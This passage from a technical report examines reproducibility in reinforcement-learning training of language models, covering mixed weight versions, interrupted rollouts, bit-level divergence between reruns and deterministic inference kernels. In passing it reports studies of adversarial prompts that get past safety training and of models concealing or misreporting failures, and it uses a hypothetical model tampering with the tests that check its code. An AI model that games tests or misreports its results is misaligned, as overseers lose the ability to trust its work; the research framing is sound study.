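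The switch positions are the hardest to control because they depend on timing. If the engine generates 50 tokens a second for each response, weights that arrive two seconds late in the replay move the first switch from token 3,000 to token 3,100. Version 5 then generates 100 tokens that version 6 generated in the original run.

The cache policy affects replay even if the two choices give nearly equal probabilities. When the engine recomputes the cache, it processes many tokens together instead of one at a time, and Qin and colleagues found in tests that this usually changes the bits in ordinary engines. A replay therefore has to recompute the cache at the same points as the original run, unless the kernels give the same bits both ways.

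A software upgrade can also change how an engine loads weights, as happened when ServiceNow moved PipelineRL to the new vLLM engine.

### Whether mixing versions harms learning

Sheng and colleagues argue that mixing weight versions within a response slows learning, so Laminar generates each response with a single version. In their tests on mathematics, Laminar processed an average of 1.39 times as many tokens per second as AReaL, and its reward rose faster.

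That comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing. AReaL used a modified SGLang and Megatron, while Laminar used vLLM and FSDP. For the training algorithm, AReaL used its own method for stale data and Laminar used a form of GRPO. Any of these differences could have affected the reward.

Piché and colleagues found that, for the same number of training samples, PipelineRL's reward was indistinguishable from that of conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per round, even though PipelineRL used older tokens. The oldest came from weights more than 50,000 samples behind the current ones, or about 49 updates at 1,024 samples per update.

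They explain this with the effective sample size, which measures how unequal the importance weights are:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (N × sum of the squared weights)

Here N is the number of samples. Four samples with equal weights score 1, but weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 score 64/112, or 0.57, because one sample dominates. PipelineRL scored about the same as conventional training with 8 updates per round, so most of its data was still close to the current policy even though some tokens were very old.

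The conventional runs also used stale data, so this comparison doesn't isolate mixing either. A direct test would use the same software and algorithm, keep the average staleness equal, and change only whether each response comes from one version of the weights or several. Even without such a test, PipelineRL's results make serious harm from mixing unlikely at these response lengths and learning rates.

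### Interrupted rollouts and length bias

Rollouts can also stop because a machine fails or a more urgent job takes the GPUs. DeepSeek describes a system that handled both during the training of its DeepSeek-V4 models by keeping a write-ahead log for every request and adding each token as soon as the engine generates it. If another job takes the GPUs, the engine pauses, saves the key-value cache of its unfinished requests, and later continues from the log and the cache. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the engine rebuilds it by processing the logged tokens again.

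Restarting an interrupted response would be simpler, but DeepSeek points out that this introduces a length bias. Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the others makes the finished responses shorter on average than those the policy normally produces.

The bias can be large. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens half the time and 20,000 tokens the other half, and the chance of an interruption is 5% per 1,000 tokens. A short response finishes with probability 0.95 and a long one with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. If the system restarts interrupted responses with new random numbers until one finishes, the share of short responses is

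0.95 / (0.95 + 0.36) ≈ 73%

The trainer would receive 73% short responses instead of 50%, and the model would learn from a distribution that depends on how often machines fail.

A fixed seed could remove this bias. DeepSeek notes that if the engine is batch-invariant and deterministic, restarting with the same seed reproduces the response, so a long response stays long. But the engine has to regenerate every token, which DeepSeek considers far less efficient than continuing from the log. DeepSeek therefore recovers rollouts from the log, even though it built batch-invariant kernels.

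The seed reproduces the response only if the weights are also the same. If the trainer has updated them since the interruption, the restarted response may be different and shorter, and the bias can return. The engine would have to go back to the old weights to prevent this. Continuing from the log preserves the text already generated whether or not the weights have changed, but if they have, the saved cache is out of date and the system must again either keep or recompute it.

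A similar bias can appear in systems that save only part of the text. *Iris* (2026), which trains a search agent, stops unfinished sessions once a step has enough complete ones and resumes them in the next step from the last completed turn. The model has to write any interrupted turn again, and longer turns are more likely to be interrupted.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that long rollouts and those with many tool calls fail more often, so discarding only the failed ones would bias their group's average reward. The system instead discards the whole group, which protects the comparison within each group but also throws away completed rollouts. If each rollout independently has a 2% chance of failing, a group of 16 has a 28% chance of losing at least one. Questions that lead to long episodes would also lose more of their groups, so some bias could remain in the mix of questions.

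For agents, the state of the environment matters as well as the text. DeepSeek keeps an ordered log of every command an agent runs in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the result of each. After an interruption, the system returns the logged results of finished commands, because running them again could cause errors, such as adding the same line to a file twice. DeepSeek says these logs also allow it to reproduce any past session.

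### What systems record

Current systems keep different parts of this history.

| Source | Record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Policy version and log-probability of every token | Measuring staleness and choosing which rollouts to discard |
| *Iris* | Tokens, log-probabilities, weight versions and which tokens count in the loss, stored for each part of the conversation | Resuming rollouts and correcting for old weights |
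| Senghaas and colleagues | Number of policies that contributed to a rollout | Discarding rollouts with too many |
| DeepSeek | Every token as the engine generates it, and the cache when another job takes the GPUs | Resuming interrupted rollouts |

Correction methods mostly use the log-probabilities rather than the version numbers. PipelineRL multiplies each token's contribution by its importance ratio, capped at 5. *Iris* uses truncated importance sampling, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also combines partial rollouts with an off-policy correction. If the engine recorded each token's probability when it drew the token, the ratio's denominator is correct whichever version was in use, even if the cache was computed with older weights.

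Recomputing the probabilities later is riskier. A trainer that uses a single copy of the old weights for the whole response makes the labelling error from the example. To choose the right weights, it would need a record of which version generated each token, and even that would not be enough if generation had reused a cache computed with earlier weights.

Version numbers are mainly useful for filtering. Senghaas and colleagues discard a rollout if more than a set number of policy versions contributed to it. With a limit of two, their system would discard the 8,000-token rollout above. If the last update had arrived after the rollout finished, only two versions would have contributed and the trainer would have used the rollout. Like other staleness filters, this rule is more likely to discard long rollouts.

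Li and colleagues' filter, PACE, uses the log-probabilities as well, to set its discount for generation staleness. When new weights arrive, the engine computes new log-probabilities for the part of the response it has already written. The average size of the change is the "Prefix Forgetting Score":

score = (1/m) × Σ |new log-probability − recorded log-probability|

where m is the number of tokens written so far. For three tokens whose probabilities change from 0.50 to 0.55, from 0.20 to 0.18 and not at all, the score is 0.067. A lower score means a larger discount. The score affects only which rollouts the trainer receives, and leaves the training objective unchanged.

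A system that stores only tokens and their log-probabilities can train correctly on a rollout that spans several weight updates, because the log-probabilities are enough to correct the training update. But it may be unable to generate the rollout again, because log-probabilities don't identify the weights that produced them.

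## Do bit-level differences change what the model learns?

In experiments so far, reruns have mostly produced models with similar average scores, but the models can differ widely in particular behaviours, including some that matter for safety. If reruns usually produced models that behaved indistinguishably, even when every weight differed, exact replay would matter to few people other than auditors.

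### From one token to a different policy

The amplification starts when two tokens are nearly tied and a rounding difference leads the two runs to choose different ones. Suppose this happens to one token in a million. A step with 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens samples about 4.1 million tokens, so about four would differ between the runs. Real rates can be far higher. The second section's estimate for greedy decoding in BF16 on two types of GPU was about 3,000 changes per million tokens.

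If the four changes fall at random points in four different rollouts, each replaces about 4,000 tokens, and together they alter 0.4% of the step's data. One of the four rollouts may end in a wrong answer instead of a right one, which also changes the advantages of every other rollout in its group. Even if all four rewards stay the same, the trainer computes a different gradient because the text is different.

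After that update, the two runs have different weights. Nearly every score in the next step then differs slightly, so more near ties resolve differently. Switching to deterministic kernels at this point would not make the runs match again, because the data now come from two different policies.

*ReFold* (2026), a paper on managing the context of long-running agents, shows how often such differences change an outcome. It ran seven agent configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0, and attributes the variation to batched decoding. In six of the seven pairs of runs, 5 to 11 tasks switched between solved and unsolved, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so the total solved changed by only 1 to 3. The seventh configuration, which ran closest to its context limit, solved 17 tasks the first time and 25 the second. Changes in individual tasks matter for RL even when the total is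 stable, because the trainer uses the reward of each rollout.

### Early evidence from a video game

Researchers measured this amplification before anyone trained language models with RL at scale. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari Breakout with deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. When they gave every source of randomness its own seed and used deterministic GPU operations, five runs produced identical learning curves. The same program produced a different curve on a second machine with a different GPU and different software.

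They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each. When only the GPU operations were nondeterministic, the standard deviation of the final score was 12.4% of the mean. It was 16.9% when only the seed for the agent's exploratory moves varied, and 43.6% when only the initial weights varied. Five runs on one game give only rough estimates, but rounding differences alone clearly had a substantial effect.

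Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "cascading effect". The agents had identical experiences for tens of thousands of game steps, until accumulated rounding differences changed an action. From then on they learned from different games, and their scores drifted further apart.

This kind of divergence can also occur when a model learns from a fixed dataset rather than from its own actions. According to Chang and colleagues, Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of one initial weight in an image classifier, with training otherwise deterministic, caused about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness.

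### Pretraining the same model again

The same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues show how far this divergence can go in a language model. The study is about which adversarial prompts, meaning prompts written to get past safety training, a model fails to refuse.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models of one billion parameters, made from 25 sets of pretraining data with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, using two different seeds for the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts and recorded the share that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares across the prompts for pairs of models.

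Twenty responses give a noisy estimate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The study therefore corrects for the noise:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

A model's reliability is the correlation between two halves of its responses, adjusted to the full 20 responses. If two models each have a reliability of 0.945, a raw correlation of 0.930 between them is corrected to 0.984. A corrected correlation of 1 means that the two models agree as closely as the noise allows.

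| Pair of models | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different seed for the safety training | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed therefore changed which prompts succeeded almost as much as changing the pretraining data did. Of the prompts that succeeded against one model at least 90% of the time, 75% did so against another model from the same base, compared with 61% against a model with a different pretraining seed.

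Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical initial weights and the same data order. They then gave each rerun the same safety training as the other models.

The reruns had corrected correlations of 0.839 and 0.842 with the original and 0.851 with each other, which average to the 0.844 reported earlier. On the same pretraining data, models with different pretraining seeds averaged 0.814 and models that shared a base averaged 0.985, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those averages. The two reruns used the same kind of hardware and the same software, so GPU nondeterminism is the remaining explanation for their disagreement.

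The small advantage of a shared seed depends on the prompts. On harmless prompts, which a model may also refuse by mistake, models with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than models with different seeds (0.851). Two further runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and sharing either one had no detectable effect on the main result.

In a test of three runs over 100 steps, nearly all the weight tensors differed after the first step. The overall difference was about 2.5 parts in a million at that point and about 2% by step 100. The logged loss, printed to four digits, did not differ until somewhere between step 7 and step 26. At the end of full pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a model trained with a different seed. Chang and colleagues suspect that the backward pass of attention causes the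 differences, but they did not isolate it.

Both reruns were successful reproductions by the usual measures, which did not detect any of this. The final loss on held-out text was 2.649 for one rerun and 2.652 for the other, while the three original models on that dataset averaged 2.655. On ten standard benchmarks, the reruns averaged 58.1% and 57.8%, and the originals 57.9%.

### Does this carry over to RL?

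The reruns may be a poor guide to RL. They repeated only one base model, with one billion parameters, and started from random weights, whereas an RL run starts from a model that has already done most of its learning. The study's own safety training also started from a trained model, and there the seed made little difference.

Rounding differences had even less effect. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same seeds but divided the work differently among the GPUs, which changed how sums were grouped and therefore rounded. The repeated models had different weights, but their corrected correlation with the first versions was 0.9999. Models can therefore differ at the bit level without a measurable change in the behaviour under study.

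But that safety training involved no RL, only supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference optimisation on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. A small difference in weights therefore could not change the later training data the way it does in RL, where the model generates its own. Only repeated RL runs can show which consideration matters more.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, ran such an experiment by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They measured the share of puzzles the model solved and how often it admitted a failure instead of keeping quiet about it or claiming success. Before RL began, the model had learned from examples to report failures. RL rewarded solving the puzzle but did not directly reward honesty about failure, and the main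 runs had no KL penalty.

Feng and colleagues did six runs with the same seed, data order and batch size. The runs differed only in how the trainer divided each batch into micro-batches, the portions it processes in turn before adding up their gradients. In exact arithmetic, every division would give the same gradient. As a control, they repeated runs with an unchanged division, and all five repeats were bitwise identical.

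| Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs, same seed, different micro-batches | 33% to 46% | 19% to 85% |
| 20 runs, different seeds | 34% to 49% | 26% to 90% |

Changing the rounding changed the model's honesty about as much as changing the seed did. This is the clearest evidence that bit-level differences can change what a language model learns in RL, because the objective and data schedule stayed the same and the control rules out other sources of variation. However, the evidence comes from only six runs of a small model on one puzzle.

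The outcome was also undecided well into training. Feng and colleagues restored the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times to step 300, changing only the random numbers used to sample later rollouts. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The typical standard deviation within a test was 10 percentage points. These continuations did not vary the rounding, but a token changed by rounding redirects a rollout just as a different random draw would.

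### Why some behaviours repeat and others don't

RL pushes every run towards a higher reward, so runs tend to end with similar scores even if they differ along the way. It puts much less pressure on behaviours that hardly affect the reward. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the examples before RL included the phrase but gave no rule for its use, its frequency after RL ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. They then made the phrase depend on a marker in the prompt, so the model had to use it with one marker and omit it with the other. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly.

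A behaviour the reward ignores can therefore still be repeatable if earlier training clearly specified when it should occur. The repeatability of admitting failure fell between that of the two versions of the phrase.

The spread was not large in every experiment. Feng and colleagues found that admitted failures varied widely across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and 8 runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, but the share of puzzles solved also varied more in those runs. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. With a stabilised form of PPO, admissions still varied, though less than with GRPO.

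Changing the training objective can also reduce the spread between runs. Feng and colleagues added a KL penalty on wrong but correctly formatted responses, which discouraged the model from drifting from its starting policy. The standard deviation of admitted failures fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points in the small model and from 28 to 9 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The small model solved fewer puzzles as a result, while the larger one solved slightly more. A developer can make a behaviour more consistent across runs without making the arithmetic deterministic, but this doesn't make exact replay possible.

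### Average scores across repeated runs

Most other studies that repeat RL runs change the seed, so they show how much runs of the same recipe vary, but not how much of that variation could come from rounding alone. If the six Countdown runs are a guide, rounding could cause a good deal of it.

Repeated runs usually reach similar average scores. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to operate graphical interfaces, repeated a GRPO run with three seeds, and accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used three seeds for RL on coding problems and found standard deviations of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by about 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks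 and 2 on another, even though one run used a different learning rate.

Narrower measurements are less dependable. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained an agent five times and measured how often it made one particular click. The rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, yet all five runs were close to perfect at recognising when a task was finished. The paper's most distinctive claim had rested on a single run, and the repeats did not support it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether a model's reasoning is faithful, repeated RL with an accuracy reward on three seeds and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on that reasoning. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reported a statistically significant conclusion that another run contradicts.

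Two models can have the same average score but solve different problems. If each solves 60 of 100 problems, there could be as many as 80 that only one of them solves. Close agreement on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a rerun has reproduced the original model. Average scores can also diverge, most visibly when the training-inference mismatch makes the reward collapse in one run and not in another.

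### What a failed rerun says about the cause

This variation makes it harder to trace a behaviour to its cause. Suppose a model tampers with the tests that check its code, and its developers suspect a faulty reward rule. They train again with the rule still in place, and the new model does not tamper. The rule could still have caused the tampering in the first model, because it may make tampering likely without producing it every time.

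Some hypothetical numbers show how little one rerun reveals. Suppose that tampering appears in 40% of runs if the rule is to blame, and in 5% of runs if it isn't. A clean rerun then has a probability of 0.60 if the rule is to blame and 0.95 if it isn't. If the developers first thought the two explanations equally likely, the probability that the rule is to blame becomes

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

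One clean rerun has lowered the developers' suspicion only from 50% to 39%. Five in a row would lower it to about 9%, but they may not be able to afford that many.

The opposite experiment has a similar weakness. If the developers remove the rule and the tampering disappears, they may wrongly conclude that the rule caused it. If tampering appears in 40% of runs with or without the rule, 60% of reruns would be clean anyway. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a version of this error in its own earlier work on fine-tuning, which compared recipes on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score. When it varied only the seed, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

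Exact re-execution would not fully solve the problem, even though every later difference would then stem from removing the rule. Removing the rule also changes tokens, gradients and later rollouts in ways unrelated to tampering, and an irrelevant change might have made the behaviour disappear too. In the Countdown experiment, a different division into micro-batches raised admitted failures from 19% to 85%.

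The developers therefore need control runs with irrelevant changes, such as a different micro-batch size or the removal of a few random questions. If the tampering still appears in nearly all the control runs but repeatedly disappears without the rule, the rule is probably responsible. If it disappears about as often in the controls, the experiment shows only that the behaviour is fragile.

Continuing from saved states, as Feng and colleagues did, can narrow the search with less compute than full reruns. Suppose 2 of 10 continuations from step 1,000 develop the tampering, compared with 9 of 10 from step 2,000. The behaviour then became likely somewhere between those steps, and the developers can concentrate on the rollouts and rewards from that part of the original run. This method requires complete checkpoints and several continuations from each, but no continuation has to match the original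 run bit for bit.

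## How do batch-invariant kernels work, and where do they fall short?

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a token in the same order whatever else the GPU is processing. The order may depend on the length of the sum, which is the same in every run, but not on the size of the batch. To achieve this on one GPU, Thinking Machines had to rewrite only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. The rest of the forward pass treats each number separately, so it has no sums to reorder.

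### One fixed order for each operation

RMSNorm rescales the numbers that represent a token. It squares them, takes the mean, and divides each number by the square root of that mean. For a token with 4,096 numbers, this means adding 4,096 squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's row to one core, which always adds the squares in the same order. In a larger batch, each core works through more rows.

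A batch with fewer rows than cores leaves some cores idle. An ordinary kernel then splits each row among several cores, which changes the order of the sums. The simplest way for a batch-invariant kernel to avoid this is to leave the cores idle, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway. It can also split every row in the same way at every batch size, but this does unnecessary work when the batch is large.

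In matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for all batches, and it never uses split-K. This wastes computation on small batches. If the instruction processes 256 rows at a time and the batch has only 32, seven eighths of the work is on padding. Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, and much larger losses at very small batch sizes.

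Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums get longer as the text does, and a single core would take too long to process a long cache. The kernel therefore has to split the cache among cores at points that don't depend on the load.

In the second section's example, an ordinary kernel divided a cache of 1,000 tokens into four splits of 250, or into a different number of splits on a busier GPU. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split instead of the number of splits. With a size of 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three splits of 256 and one of 232.

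The kernel fixes the size of each split rather than the number of splits, because the engine may process a token alone or together with others from its sequence. With four equal splits, the cuts come after tokens 300, 600 and 900 if the engine processes 1,200 tokens at once, but after tokens 250, 500 and 750 if it generates the 1,000th token by itself. The sum for the 1,000th token then has different subtotals in the two cases. With a fixed split size of 256 tokens, the cuts in that sum come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 both times.

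The keys and values also need a consistent layout. In the second section's example, a kernel that handled 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones needed five blocks instead of four. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins.

Even with a batch-invariant kernel, the scheduler can change the result by cutting a prompt partway through a split. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk and a split size of 2,048. SGLang would normally fill the chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. The cut then falls inside the second prompt's second split, and its position depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the next split whole for a later chunk.

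DeepSeek took a different approach to attention in DeepSeek-V4 and wrote two kernels. One computes a whole sequence on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to occupy every core. The other spreads a sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between the kernels without changing any bits of the result. On a GPU with 132 cores, for example, 140 sequences would fill all the cores once and leave eight over, which the multi-core kernel can finish faster. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS is not batch-invariant.

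### Drawing tokens with a seed

Batch-invariant kernels make the logits repeatable. For the random draws, SGLang uses the seeded Gumbel-max sampler from the first two sections.

A hash function turns the seed into a number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token at each position. The sampler converts this into noise and picks the token with the highest total:

noise = −log(−log u)

total = logit / temperature + noise

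Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the hash gives 0.30 for the first token and 0.80 for the second. The noise values are −0.19 and 1.50, so the totals are 1.81 and 2.50, and the sampler picks the second token.

The method still samples from the model's distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so over many seeds the first token wins with probability

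1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 1)) = 0.73

which is exactly the probability that the model gives it. With more than two candidates, the method likewise reproduces every token's probability.

In GRPO, each response in a group needs a different seed. With a shared seed, a batch-invariant engine would give 16 identical responses to the same question, all with the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

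### What a fixed order costs

Thinking Machines timed its kernels on one GPU with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42, still 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into making the kernels fast.

LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on the same kernels and tested it with Qwen3-8B. The tests used one prompt in batches of different sizes, batches that mixed short and long prompts, and batches of prompts that shared prefixes of different lengths. The table shows how many distinct outputs each prompt produced in 50 trials.

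| Attention kernels | One prompt, varying batch | Three prompts in mixed batches | Shared beginnings of 1, 511, 2,048 and 4,097 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer, normal mode | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 |
| FlashAttention 3, normal mode | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 |
| Triton, normal mode | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 |
| All three, deterministic mode | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

To measure speed, LMSYS ran 256 requests on one H200 GPU, with inputs and outputs of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens each. Deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer with FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, an average of 34.35%, and 45% to 55% longer with Triton. LMSYS presents the 34.35% as an improvement on Thinking Machines' 62%, but its outputs were at least ten times as long as those in Thinking Machines' test, so the figures are not directly comparable.

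If generation takes 80% of an RL step and becomes 34% slower, the whole step takes about 27% longer. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Other measurements show larger losses. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared matrix multiplication kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the Thinking Machines kernel 194, a loss of 63% rather than 20%. They attribute the gap to split-K and to features of newer GPUs that the batch-invariant kernel does not use. In a test of SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests, switching to deterministic mode cut throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415. Only one request needed determinism, but all 11 slowed down because they shared the batch.

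*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 300 requests modelled on real traffic. Ordinary vLLM finished in 37 seconds, and the batch-invariant mode took about 124. Both teams propose an alternative to batch-invariant kernels, so they have some interest in showing that these kernels are slow. But the results are plausible, particularly for small batches, where Thinking Machines also found the largest losses. RL produces small batches at the end of each synchronous step, when only the longest rollouts are still running.

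DeepSeek says its pair of attention kernels makes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible, but this is the developer's own assessment of kernels written for one family of models. The claim suggests that much of the slowdown elsewhere comes from kernels that nobody has optimised yet, though part of it is unavoidable because a fixed order of operations rules out the fastest method for some batch sizes.

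### More than one GPU

Batch-invariant kernels do not fix the order of sums across several GPUs. Zhang and colleagues used these kernels and still got an average of 7.87 different answers per AIME problem across their 12 configurations.

On one GPU, all three batch sizes gave the same answer. On two GPUs they also agreed with each other, because there are only two subtotals and a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic. With four or eight GPUs, the order in which the subtotals are added matters, so the answer could change with every batch size. The four GPU counts therefore allow at most 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different answers.

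Their solution, tree-based invariant kernels, arranges every such sum as a fixed binary tree. Suppose a sum consists of eight tiles, t1 to t8. One GPU would normally add them from left to right, while two GPUs would add four each and then combine the results:

One GPU: ((((((t1 + t2) + t3) + t4) + t5) + t6) + t7) + t8

Two GPUs: (((t1 + t2) + t3) + t4) + (((t5 + t6) + t7) + t8)

The tree uses the same grouping in both cases:

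((t1 + t2) + (t3 + t4)) + ((t5 + t6) + (t7 + t8))

A single GPU computes the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes half, and with four, each computes one pair. The GPUs then combine their results along the upper branches of the same tree. Zhang and colleagues prove that the grouping stays the same for any power-of-two number of GPUs, provided the tiles divide evenly among them.

Real layers don't always have a power-of-two number of tiles. For example, a sum of 6,144 products in Qwen3-1.7B makes 24 tiles of 256. The kernel can first add these tiles in groups of three and then use the eight results as the leaves of the tree. The method also needs its own code for combining results between GPUs, because NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, uses a tree only between machines and a chain within each machine.

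With these kernels added to the batch-invariant ones, all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested answered each problem identically in every configuration. But when memory ran short, vLLM split up prompts in ways the user could not control, and batch-invariant kernels no longer guaranteed the same output. For Qwen3-32B on two L40S GPUs, they therefore limited vLLM to one sequence at a time.

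On four H20 GPUs with Qwen3-8B and batches of 64, the batch-invariant kernels alone increased the running time by 10% to 33%, and the two sets of kernels together increased it by 22% to 63%.

The tree also lets an inference engine on four GPUs match a trainer that computes whole layers on one. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with vLLM for inference on four GPUs and FSDP for training. The tree-based kernels reduced the KL divergence between the two programs to zero. The final model answered 73% of test questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary BF16 kernels.

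The zero divergence is a firmer result than the accuracy scores. The test set had only 64 questions, so the difference between 73% and 68% is about three answers. The gap to 60% is larger and agrees with the VeXact experiments, but one small comparison is not enough to estimate the accuracy gain a team should expect.

### Repeatable output from ordinary kernels

Most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, which means that if the batch keeps the same shape, a token's output is bitwise identical whichever row it is in and whatever else is in the batch. An engine can therefore repeat its results with fast kernels if it controls the shape of the batch.

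Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the engine generate tokens in the usual way and checks them afterwards:

1. The engine generates a window of tokens, for example 64, with ordinary kernels and changing batches.
2. A verifier runs the same model over that window in a batch of fixed shape, which always gives the same result.
3. If the tokens agree, the system releases them.
4. If they differ, the system goes back to the last matching token and generates again from there.

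Checking adds relatively little overhead because the verifier processes all the tokens in a window in parallel. The system also relies on differences being rare. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then almost immediately diverged for good, so catching the first wrong token prevents all the later ones.

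LLM-42 can check only the requests that need determinism and leave the others at full speed. This is useful for a public service but not for RL, where every rollout has to be repeatable. When Zhao and colleagues required determinism for all requests, LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. LLM-42 discarded 18% of the generated tokens with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts model lost more tokens because small differences sent tokens to different experts, which would fit the routing differences between engines and trainers.

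Zhao and colleagues' own system, CORUN, prevents the differences instead of repairing them. It processes each prompt in its own batch, so other requests can't affect the batch's shape. When generating, it always runs a batch of the same size, such as 256, and fills unused places with padding. The usual kernels for attention and for communication between GPUs are not position-invariant, so CORUN turns off split-KV during generation and combines results from different GPUs in a fixed order. Each request also keeps its own random-number generator when it moves to another place in the batch.

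CORUN processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant vLLM across three large models and six workloads. Most of the gain came during generation. In the test with 300 requests, its peak generation speed was 83% of ordinary vLLM's, but it spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts one at a time.

Padding wastes a lot of computation when few requests are active. With a single request, CORUN became slower than batch-invariant vLLM once the fixed batch size exceeded 64. CORUN's gains were smallest on the workload whose last few answers were very long, because the engine kept running a batch of 256 that was nearly all padding. Zhao and colleagues recommend CORUN for RL rollouts, but a step with a few very long rollouts would have the same problem unless the engine could fill the empty places with new rollouts.

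A small direct test of CORUN's determinism compared 32 prompts run alone and in a batch of 32, with at most eight output tokens each, and all tokens and log-probabilities matched. An argument by induction gives stronger support. If two runs have the same state before a token, the fixed shape gives the same logits and the request's own random number generator gives the same number, so the state after the token is also the same. The argument holds only if every kernel is position-invariant.

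Both systems make an inference engine repeat its own results, but neither is designed to remove the training-inference mismatch. The results still depend on the shape of the batch, and a trainer normally uses other shapes. Batch-invariant kernels have an advantage here because the trainer can use them too.

### Testing the production modes

vLLM and SGLang both offer deterministic modes, but a user needs to know which changes those modes protect against. Qin and colleagues propose a definition for a whole inference system. The model, number formats, hardware and software stay fixed. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, then every output position must have bitwise identical logits and the same token in both runs. One run may have produced more tokens so far, in which case the shorter output must exactly match the beginning of the longer one.

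The definition does not include batches, chunks or caches, so none of them may affect the output. It also does not require the output to be correct, so an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

Qin and colleagues applied their four tests from the second section to the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, again with one H200 GPU and BF16. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's results matched in every comparison with both of its attention kernels, as did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. SGLang with Triton passed all the batch and chunk tests, but its results matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, and in 13 of the 14 comparisons for reused prefixes.

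On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations failed in every category:

| What varied | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 193 of 296 match | 242 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| Chunks in which the engine read the prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Prefill against decode | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
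| Reuse of a cached prefix | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

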